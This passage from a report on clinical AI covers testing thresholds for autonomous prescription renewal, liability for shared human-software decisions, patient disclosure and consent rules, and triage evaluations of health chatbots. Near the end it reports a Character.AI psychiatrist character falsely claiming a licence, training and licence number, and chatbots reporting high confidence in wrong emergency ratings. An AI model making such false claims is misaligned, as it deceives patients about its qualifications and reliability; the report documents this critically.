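| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 12% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the doctor recognises every error. If she recognises only half, 250 reviews with no errors found rule out error rates above about 2.4%, not 1.2%. She cannot recognise some errors at all. If a patient does not mention a new kidney disease and the software has no access to the medical record, the doctor reviewing the case sees the same incomplete history. She will agree with the renewal, and her agreement will count in the software's favour. More reviews of this kind would not reveal such errors, so the state would need to compare renewals with full medical records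 or follow patients for months.

The evidence is even weaker for any one type of drug. Suppose 20 of Doctronic's first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners. Even if all 20 were correct, that would be compatible with an error rate of up to 14% for those drugs. Counting 250 prescriptions for each class of drug reduces this problem but does not remove it, because one class on Doctronic's list contains allergy pills, asthma inhalers and steroids. Nolla's blocking rules raise a similar problem. If ten of its first 100 patients had a condition that should block a prescription, and the software caught all ten, it might still miss a quarter of such patients in the long run.

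A required rate of agreement, like Legion's, is better than none but leaves a good deal to chance. To exceed 98% in 250 requests, doctors can disagree with the software at most four times. Software that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run would still have about a 13% chance of passing. A company allowed to try again after failing would have another chance to pass, so the state needs to decide beforehand what happens after a failure.

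The number of reviews should depend on how much harm an error could do. If the state can accept a serious error in 1% of acne prescriptions, about 300 reviews without a serious error would be enough. If it can accept only one fatal bleed in 10,000 renewals of a blood thinner, it would need about 30,000 reviews without one. No pilot of this size will reach that number, so for such drugs a first stage without serious errors is weak grounds for ending prior review. Companies can also test on simulated patients, as Nolla did with more than 10,000 cases before launch, according to KSL. These cases are inexpensive to run and can include many rare dangers, but they are limited to dangers that someone has thought of.

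### What later review and sampling can do

Once doctors stop reviewing prescriptions in advance, they can no longer block a bad one before it is sent. With weekly review, a patient might take the wrong drug for seven days before anyone notices. That delay is usually tolerable for an acne cream, because the harm is mild and reversible, but it may be too long for a blood thinner. Later review is therefore safest where harm develops slowly and a doctor can still undo it.

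Sampling protects individual patients even less. If doctors check a random 5% of renewals, they have a 1 in 20 chance of checking any given bad one. On average, 19 bad renewals would go unchecked before a doctor saw one. There would have to be 59 bad renewals for doctors to have a 95% chance of checking at least one, or 29 if they checked 10% of renewals.

Sampling is good at detecting a general decline if the sample is large enough. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 1%. With 10,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample contains 500 cases and has a more than 99% chance of including at least one error. With 400 renewals a month, it contains 20 cases and has an 18% chance. The state's agreements set the sample as a percentage, but a minimum number of reviews would make more sense, especially for a small pilot. Doctors could also review a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs and a smaller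 share for vitamins.

Nolla must also report serious adverse events to the state within 24 hours, and any such event returns the whole pilot to prior review. This is a strong safeguard when someone connects the harm with the prescription. But a patient who falls may not realise that a blood pressure drug caused the fall, and the doctor who treats the injury may not know that software renewed the drug.

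### Is this safer than how refills work today?

The state's best argument is that ordinary refills get less attention than the licensing board implied in its letter. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes clinics where a doctor covering for a colleague approves refills from a queue, with little review of recent tests. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. In Utah, a pharmacist may give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Doctronic's software asks every patient about side effects and other medicines, which may well be more than a busy doctor does.

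The office concedes that this comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, neither of which is possible in a text conversation. The office also accepts that changes in a patient's tests and symptoms matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's drugs mainly treat. An emergency refill is meant to cover a gap until someone reaches the prescriber, whereas Doctronic's renewals can take the prescriber's place for up to 90 days at a time.

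The potential benefits are also uncertain. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, another of Doctronic's founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but his figure includes people who cannot afford the drug, and faster renewals would not help them. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefit and had postponed most measurements of it to later stages.

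A patient who has run out of blood pressure pills and cannot see a doctor for weeks may be safer with an imperfect renewal than with none. But the state cannot yet say whether the software is safer than ordinary care overall, because nobody has measured how often ordinary refills in Utah are wrong. To find out, it could have independent doctors score a sample of refills from clinics and from Doctronic, without telling them which came from software, and then compare what happened to both groups of patients.

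## Who answers for harm when the decision was shared?

When a patient is harmed, a claim usually starts with the clinician, because the clinician's mistake is the easiest to prove. Patients can also sue the hospital and the developer, but they need much more evidence to win. So liability doesn't follow control, and whoever set an alert threshold or chose a prediction target may not pay when that choice harms a patient.

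### Can there be harm that nobody is responsible for?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He reasoned that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The maker of a machine that learns from data did not write its rules, and the user cannot see them, so neither can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

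Verdicchio and Perin (2022) argue in *When Doctors and AI Interact* that responsibility stays with the people who design, make, sell and use the system, even though machine learning has greatly reduced programmers' direct involvement. Software cannot take over that responsibility because it is not aware of its decisions as its own. People therefore have to manage the risks beforehand and can be responsible if they fail to.

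People can also accept responsibility in advance for errors they cannot predict one by one. San Diego's team did not know which septic patients its alert would miss, but it expected to miss about a fifth of them and chose to go ahead. The team is responsible for that choice even if it could not foresee a particular death. Several parties can also share responsibility, as when a developer picks a poor target and a hospital skips local testing, though sharing lets each party blame the others. These replies narrow Matthias's gap considerably, but they work less well for a failure that careful testing could not have revealed.

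In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the human operator of an automated system, as the person nearest an accident, would get most of the blame even if she had little control over it. Elish compared the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the system and its makers.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument about medicine. A doctor who gets a treatment recommendation from an AI system can accept it or make her own decision instead. She did not design the system and may not know that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Yet NHS guidance in England requires a professional to make the final decision and warns that she may be legally accountable for it. Lawton and colleagues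 compare her to a Tesla driver. In many crashes, the car's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, but in the UK the driver would probably still be liable.

They base this on how the law works and give no figures on how often clinicians lose such cases. Many clinicians expect to be blamed. In interviews for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, clinicians feared being sued for not acting on a warning, or for acting too slowly. One imagined a warning arriving while they were off sick. A psychiatrist quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that if a doctor trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault".

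Some legal duties also require more than an individual doctor can do. Discriminatory harm from algorithms rarely shows in a single case. Yet according to the AMA, which objected, a federal anti-discrimination rule required physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such harm.

### What a patient has to prove

To win a negligence claim against a doctor (malpractice, in the US), a patient has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused an injury. English courts generally ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what the doctor did, and whether that view is logically defensible. Most US states compare the doctor with a reasonably competent one in the same field. Both tests concern the doctor's conduct, so bad advice from software is not a defence by itself.

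The legal standard of care can change as doctors adopt new tools. W. Nicholson Price II, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the law encouraged doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who gave standard care was usually safe from liability, even if the software had suggested something better. Once most doctors use a tool, ignoring it could become negligent.

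Causation is often the hardest part of a negligence claim. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor had wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless. The delay cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%, but Britain's highest court rejected his claim because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay.

Requiring proof that a decision more likely than not caused a patient's harm can let the people who control a system avoid paying for harm spread across many patients. Suppose a hospital carelessly raises its sepsis threshold, and survival among 1,000 septic patients falls from 90% to 85%. Deaths rise from 100 to 150, so the change caused 50 of them. For any one of the 150 patients who died, the probability that the change caused the death is one in three, so no family could meet the standard of proof on these figures alone. The hospital's logs could help some families by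 showing which patients had scores between the old and new thresholds. Some US states also allow claims for a lost chance of recovery.

A hospital can be liable in two ways. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself, but the patient must first prove that the employee was at fault. The hospital also owes patients a duty of its own, which it could breach by failing to train staff or by switching on a model it had good reason to think unreliable. Lawton and colleagues expect patients to prefer the claim against the doctor, because it requires less evidence and vicarious liability ensures that someone can pay.

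*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that fault matters even when the employer pays, because a lawsuit still harms the doctor professionally and personally, and software companies escape the financial pressure to improve their products. It adds that professional regulators can remove bad doctors but have no comparable power over software companies. This contrast is only partly true, since device regulators can act against unsafe products, but it fits decision support that is exempt from device rules.

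### Why suing the developer is difficult

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, often without proof that it was careless. According to Lawton and colleagues, the 1987 law in England and Wales is poorly suited to software. Software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product. Courts judge whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so the rules do not cover later updates and learning. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

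Even when those rules apply, the patient has to identify the defect. A wrong output does not prove a defect, because software that catches 95% of brain bleeds will miss one in 20 while working as advertised. She might have to show that it missed more than the developer claimed, or that it failed for patients like her and the developer gave no warning. Proving either usually takes expensive experts and access to the developer's data.

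US law raises further obstacles. A manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had gone through full premarket approval, though few AI devices have. American courts have also hesitated to treat software as a product, but this may be changing. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over Character.AI's companion chatbot go ahead.

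Court decisions about clinical software are scarce, and some concern programs much simpler than AI. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a US appeals court revived a claim that Cerner's ordering software was badly designed and had misled hospital staff about a patient's care. The court did not find Cerner liable, but the case shows that a patient can sue the software's maker as well as the doctor who used it.

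A doctor who loses a case in England can ask the developer to contribute to the damages. She then has to prove that the developer is also liable, which raises the same difficulties, and the developer may have excluded such claims by contract.

### One brain bleed, four outcomes

A patient arrives at a hospital with signs of a stroke. If a blood clot is the cause, a clot-dissolving drug may help, but if the patient is bleeding into the brain, the drug can make the injury much worse. A radiologist therefore uses software to help check a CT scan for bleeding. This patient has a bleed, and the result depends on both the software and the radiologist.

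| Software | Radiologist | What happens | Likely claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the bleed | Follows | Doctors withhold the drug | None |
| Flags the bleed | Overrides | The drug worsens the bleed | Against the radiologist and her employer |
| Finds no bleed | Follows | The drug worsens the bleed | Against the radiologist if she should have seen it; otherwise the hospital or developer, with difficulty |
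| Finds no bleed | Overrides | Doctors withhold the drug | None |

If the radiologist overrides a correct flag, the patient's lawyer can point to hospital records showing that she received a warning. Her decision may still have been reasonable if most of the software's flags are false or the bleed is hard to see. The hospital may share the fault if it gave her only a minute for each scan.

If the software misses a bleed and the radiologist agrees with it, a court would ask whether a competent radiologist should have found the bleed. She could be liable for missing an obvious one, even though automation bias made it harder to see. If the bleed was subtle, she may have done nothing wrong, and the patient would have to claim against the hospital or the developer. If neither of them was careless and the software performed as advertised, the patient may get no compensation.

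The radiologist might argue that relying on good software is like consulting a colleague. Lawton and colleagues mention this comparison and cite *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1987), in which a junior doctor placed a catheter in the wrong blood vessel of a premature baby and asked a senior colleague to check it. The colleague missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held that the junior doctor had met his duty by asking, but that the senior doctor had been negligent. Software cannot be sued, so a court that excused the radiologist for relying on it would need to find another party at fault or leave the patient without compensation.

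Suppose another patient has a clot and no bleed, but the software flags a bleed. If the radiologist follows the flag, doctors withhold a drug that might have helped. The patient may struggle to win a lawsuit, because many patients remain disabled even with the drug. Following a false flag is therefore legally safer for the radiologist than overriding a true one, although both can do serious harm.

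### What mock jurors decided

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in May 2025, 1,334 US adults judged whether a radiologist was liable in two hypothetical cases. The participants were 18 to 89 years old and spoke English as their primary language, 2 Minute Medicine reports. In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer, which led to delayed treatment and death.

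The researchers randomly assigned participants to five conditions, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One version of the case left out AI. In the others, software had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the software was wrong. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, gives the share who held the radiologist liable:

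| Missed abnormality | Software missed it too | Software found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in each case, but participants judged it more harshly when software had found the abnormality. One of the researchers told Brown University that this could leave a radiologist worse off with AI than without it.

When participants learned that half of the software's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. A hospital that knows its software's false-alarm rate could therefore help a radiologist defend a reasonable override. This gives hospitals another reason to test software on their own patients and keep the results.

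These verdicts give doctors a reason to follow a flag they think is wrong. Suppose a radiologist sees nothing on 1,000 flagged scans, but 20 of them contain a bleed. If she overrides every flag, she misses all 20 bleeds. If all 20 patients sued and juries behaved like the participants, about 15 would win, compared with 10 if the software had missed the bleeds too. If she follows every flag, she misses none, but the other 980 patients may have unnecessary tests or lose a useful treatment, and few of them would sue.

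An earlier experiment also suggests that deferring to AI is safer. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults cases in which AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment. Doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting advice to give standard care. They got no similar protection when they rejected advice to give unusual care and gave standard care instead.

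A follow-up to the NEJM AI experiment tested whether doctors could reduce their malpractice risk by changing how they work. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. He read the scan either once, after seeing the flag, or twice, before and after using the AI. Jurors sided with the patient less often when he read it twice, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer, so radiologists face a trade-off.

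Both versions of the fictional radiologist missed the bleed, so the second reading made him look more careful without helping the patient. The fictional case does not show whether a second reading helps real patients. If it does not, hospitals could be paying for extra reading time mainly to protect themselves in court.

None of these studies measured how doctors respond to the risk of being sued. The jurors also judged invented cases, while jurors in a real trial would hear expert witnesses and a judge's instructions. Many claims settle before trial. Bernstein told Penn State that people's views of AI and human liability are changing quickly. The experiments are good evidence that an AI flag can influence a verdict, but the percentages may be different in real courts.

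### The new rules in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes several of the obstacles patients face. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier ones. Hospitals may therefore use products under both sets of rules for years.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud. It exempts free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A developer can be liable for defects that arise after sale from its updates, from the system's continued learning or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) adds that drug and device companies count as manufacturers when they put AI into devices, apps or patient support programmes.

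Patients must still prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. A company's terms of use cannot exclude its liability to an injured patient.

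Under the directive, a developer is liable for a wrong diagnosis only if the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, which need not be perfection. The developer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence. National negligence law will usually still govern harm from a hospital's poor staffing or badly chosen threshold. However, a hospital that substantially modifies a product outside the developer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

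A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped with claims against hospitals. It covered claims that someone had been at fault in providing or using AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Patients harmed by a hospital's careless use of a sound product therefore depend on national law, even though the same EU rules on defective products apply in every member state.

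### Who has agreed to pay

*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* suggests holding the developer liable when an autonomous tool makes a mistake in proper use, and the clinician liable when the tool only assists her, since she can judge the case independently. In Utah, this rule would move liability from the reviewing doctors to the company once the doctors stopped approving each prescription beforehand. The rule makes sense for autonomous systems, but for decision support it assumes that clinicians judge independently, which they often failed to do in the experiments on wrong advice.

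Some developers of autonomous systems have accepted this responsibility. The maker of LumineticsCore, the retinopathy test, takes on liability by contract. Since 2019, AMA policy has likewise held that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures and should insure against it. *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*, in Becker's Hospital Review, notes that the AMA also wanted liability to match control when doctors must use a system.

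Doctronic announced at the launch of its Utah pilot that it had malpractice insurance covering its software. Insurance provides money to pay a successful claim, but the patient still has to prove that somebody is liable. Utah officials proposed that Doctronic remove a clause denying malpractice liability. An insurer could improve safety by charging more for risky software or requiring regular checks, but it learns about errors mainly from claims, and patients cannot claim for errors they never discover.

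Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for clinicians and software companies to pay into a shared insurance scheme for harm from AI. Patients could then get compensation without a long dispute over whose error it was. But if every company paid the same premium, careful companies would subsidise careless ones, so the premium would have to depend on how well the software performs.

In October 2026, the AMA published a governance framework for AI that performs clinical functions. The framework ties accountability to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). Later that month, the AMA set out separate responsibilities for physicians, developers and health systems, and criticised contracts in which vendors shift their liability to customers (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should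 be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

A contract clause in which a hospital promises to cover an AI developer's losses can undo a court's division of damages. Suppose a court orders the developer to pay $600,000 of a $1 million award and the hospital to pay the rest. Under such a clause, the hospital could end up paying the full $1 million. The patient suing them would probably not know about the clause, but it would leave the developer with less reason to fix the fault.

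On 9 November, the AMA adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who reject its advice. The policy also calls for the vendor, manufacturer or distributor of a defective product to be liable for it, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Legal protection for overrides would counter the pressure to defer to AI that the juror experiments suggest. But if it covered every override, it would also protect a doctor who carelessly dismissed a correct warning. A narrower law could specify that disagreeing with AI is not in itself evidence of negligence, and leave courts to judge the doctor's reasons.

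The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in limiting their liability. States have started to place duties on hospitals. California passed a law in 2026 requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*.

### Should developers answer for generative AI?

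In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The AMA similarly says doctors should not have to prevent AI from harming patients when so much of the system is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

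There is also an economic argument for making developers pay. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million to correct a fault that will otherwise cause $10 million of harm. If it expects to pay a share *s* of the damages, correcting the fault saves it money only if

*s* × $10 million > $2 million

A developer that expects to pay for 10% of the harm has no financial reason to make a correction that would prevent five times as much harm as it costs. It would need to expect to pay for more than 20%.

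Developers can reply that hospitals also need a reason to be careful. If Epic paid for every case its old sepsis model missed, hospitals that have been slow to replace the model would have even less reason to do so. A developer that also had to pay for harm caused by hospitals' badly chosen thresholds and short staffing might raise its prices, refuse to sell to understaffed hospitals or leave the market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in its letter to the FDA that badly calibrated rules could push leadership in medical AI to other countries, although the letter's opening did not directly address liability.

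Generative AI makes responsibility harder to divide. When a product runs on another company's model, it can be difficult to tell which company caused an error, according to Mondaq. The patient should not have to settle that dispute. A law could let her claim compensation from the company that sold the product, which could then recover money from its supplier.

The FDA could give the provider groups only part of what they want, because state courts and legislatures largely decide who compensates injured patients. But if the FDA required more testing and monitoring, the resulting records would give patients some of the evidence they now lack when they try to sue a developer.

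## What control do patients have?

Patients may be able to find out that software is involved in their care, agree to its use or refuse it, ask for a person to decide, and say what they want treatment to achieve. They can't change an alert threshold or retrain a model. They need to know that software is involved before they can agree to it, refuse it or ask for a person to decide instead.

### Being told

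Texas has one of the broader disclosure rules in the US. Since January 2026, healthcare providers there have had to tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment, no later than the day it begins. In an emergency, they must do so as soon as reasonably possible. A second Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates.

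California's AB 3030, in force since 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. The message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. No notice is required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, so a doctor who approves a draft after a few seconds may remove the patient's only sign that software wrote it. The law also doesn't cover San Diego's sepsis alert, because the alert goes to a nurse, not the patient.

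According to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), California's newer laws include AB 489, which regulates chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, and AB 1979, which extends the state's medical confidentiality law to businesses that offer health chatbots to consumers.

In the EU, the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a system on its list of high-risk uses helps make decisions about them. People will also be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role if the decision significantly affects them and they think it has harmed their health, safety or rights. Both rules cover emergency triage, but not software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient triaged by software in an emergency department will therefore have more rights under the Act than one diagnosed by software with an eye disease.

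A notice can satisfy these laws and still be of little use. "This hospital uses AI" on an admission form does not help a patient decide anything. She would need to know what the software decides, how often it is wrong, whether a person has checked the result, and how to ask for a check.

### Consent and refusal

Disclosure laws generally require providers to tell patients about AI use, but not to ask their permission. Doctors also have an older duty to obtain informed consent to treatment. In the UK, since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015), they have had to tell patients about reasonable alternatives and any risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. A doctor could therefore have to tell a patient that no radiologist has looked at an X-ray, but is less likely to have to mention every risk score in the background. The law professor Glenn Cohen concluded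 in 2020 that US doctors would generally not be liable for failing to mention that AI had helped them form a recommendation.

An adult who is able to decide can refuse a treatment, whether a person or software recommended it. Refusing the software itself is harder. COMPOSER scores emergency patients for sepsis risk every hour without anyone asking them, and a patient who opted out would also lose the sepsis alert. Patients also need a tolerable alternative. Someone in England who insisted on a radiologist might have to join the long queue for X-ray reports, whereas people with closed-loop insulin systems can go back to manual dosing the same day.

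### Asking for a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on health data, the organisation generally needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. When the decision relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in a 2025 law but kept tighter limits for health data.

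Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which excludes most clinical software because a clinician usually decides. A clinician's token signature shouldn't be enough to avoid the rule, because European data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same might be true of a risk score that hospital staff almost always follow, but this is uncertain because the case was about loans.

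Article 22 also protects patients poorly when software fails to act. A patient whose sepsis score never triggers an alert sees no decision to contest. By the time she learns of the score, she may already have been harmed. Even a prompt human review may not help, since reviewers can introduce errors as well as remove them. The right to a human decision is therefore most valuable when the reviewer can gather information the software lacked, for example by examining the patient.

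### Setting the aims of treatment

A patient may care more about what a recommendation is meant to achieve than about who makes it. In 2019, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued that software that ranks treatments can impose a goal on patients without anyone noticing. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which labelled cancer treatments green (recommended), amber (to consider) or red (not recommended). It ranked them by statistics on disease-free survival, and McDougall interpreted its underlying value as living as long as possible.

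Some patients would give up months of life to avoid severe side effects. McDougall warned that the AI's treatment ranking does not depend on these patients' values, and that the display hides the value judgments behind it. Doctor and patient may therefore mistake the ranking for the medically correct answer. Disease-free survival is also a different goal from a long life, since a treatment can delay a cancer's return without postponing death.

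A worked example shows how much the goal matters. Suppose two patients have the same cancer, the same test results and the same two options:

| | Intensive treatment | Milder treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival | 24 months | 18 months |
| Months with severe side effects | 12 | 2 |
| Months without them | 12 | 16 |

Let *w* be how much a month with severe side effects is worth to the patient, compared with a month without them. The intensive treatment is then worth 12 + 12*w* good months, and the milder one 16 + 2*w*. The intensive treatment is better when

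12 + 12*w* > 16 + 2*w*

which means *w* > 0.4. The first patient wants as much time with her children as she can get, even if she is ill, and puts *w* at 0.8. For her, the intensive treatment is worth 21.6 good months and the milder one 17.6. The second patient dreads spending his last year in hospital and puts *w* at 0.2. For him, the figures are 14.4 and 16.4, so he should have the milder treatment. Software that ranks by survival alone in effect sets *w* to 1 and recommends the intensive treatment to both.

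Patients can still reject the top option after discussing it with their doctors, but McDougall thought this brought in their values too late, because those values should shape the ranking itself. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisited her exchange with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who objected that she had confused evidence-based advice with decision-making. Advice and decision-making are different, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that advice can influence a decision even when the doctor is free to ignore it.

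Di Nucci also thought McDougall had overlooked machine learning's potential to make medicine more personal. McDougall agreed that software could help, and called for "value-flexible" systems that ask patients about their goals and rank the options accordingly. In the example, the software would ask about side effects before ranking the options. Such software could be better than ordinary care because, according to research McDougall cites, few clinicians consistently try to involve patients in decisions.

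Asking patients for their values does not give them full control, because the developer still chooses the questions. For example, a patient who mainly wants to attend a wedding in 15 months cares about the chance of being alive and well on that day, which *w* does not capture. People also find it hard to predict how they will feel about an illness they have not had. A good system would let patients change their answers and show them whether the recommendation changes.

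### When no clinician is present

Many people now ask a chatbot before they ask a doctor, or instead of asking one. TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* (2026) cites a KFF poll in which about a third of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* reports that US users can connect their medical records, but that the product was not available in the EU, Switzerland or the UK at launch. In February, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of the product's triage advice in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls this test the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health.

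AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports on a test of ChatGPT Health for which researchers wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine. Three physicians independently assigned each case to one of four levels of urgency, from care at home to the emergency department. The researchers then made 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, which gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health did well with the two middle levels but rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent.

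The 52% is based on only four cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that it came from 33 wrong answers in 64 responses to versions of these cases. Two cases described an asthma attack and two diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, leaving five errors in 32 responses (16%) for ketoacidosis. A physician who audited the cases doubted that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

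Fraile Navarro and colleagues also criticised the format. The original prompt required a single letter as the answer and did not allow the chatbot to ask questions first. They gave the four cases to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in different formats:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
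| Original | Free text | 35% |
| A patient's own style | Free text | 50% |
| A patient's own style | Letter only | 21% |

When the messages were worded as a patient might write them and the AI answered in free text, every "miss" was advice to be seen the same day, which the graders had to count as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient should check, for example to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high. A test with only one message can't show what would happen after the patient replied.

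This is good evidence that 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they caution that their small audit is not evidence of clinical safety. Conditional advice also requires the patient to check whether the condition applies, and someone with ketoacidosis may be too confused to measure their glucose or may have no meter.

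*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested newer models on psychiatric cases, again with all the relevant facts in one message. The chatbots rated an emergency too low in 23 trials and reported high confidence each time. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all ratings, so a patient could not have used it to decide when to seek a second opinion.

Patients rarely supply all the relevant facts in one message. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) in which members of the British public used language models to assess written medical scenarios. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%. These participants were also no better than a control group at choosing where to seek care. The models,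 which included GPT-4o, are now old, but better medical knowledge alone would not fix this problem, because some participants left out important details and others received the right suggestion but did not use it.

### Pennsylvania's case against a chatbot

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, whose platform Character.AI lets users create and talk to fictional characters. One character, "Emilie", had the description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April, Emilie had had about 45,500 interactions with users.

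According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator told a chatbot called Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked about medication and its qualifications, it claimed that it could assess whether medication might help, had studied at Imperial College London and was licensed in Pennsylvania, and it gave a false licence number. The state argues that this is the unlawful practice of medicine, because the law forbids unlicensed people even to present themselves as doctors. It has asked the court to order the company to stop.

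Character.AI told Engadget that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer (*Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*). A general disclaimer is weak protection when a character gives a false licence number in answer to a direct question. In May, the New York Senate passed a bill that would stop operators from escaping liability just by telling users they are talking to a chatbot, according to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* (2026).

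The licensing approach lets a state act before anyone is hurt. Pennsylvania's complaint alleges neither injury nor wrong advice. But *The Limits of Unauthorized Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* (2026), a Hastings Center essay by Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen, points out that developers can avoid such cases by stopping their chatbots from claiming a licence. The state would then have to show that the conversation itself was medical practice. That is especially difficult in mental health, where talking is often the treatment and the same exchange could be emotional support or therapy.

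### More control for the patient, or for the developer?

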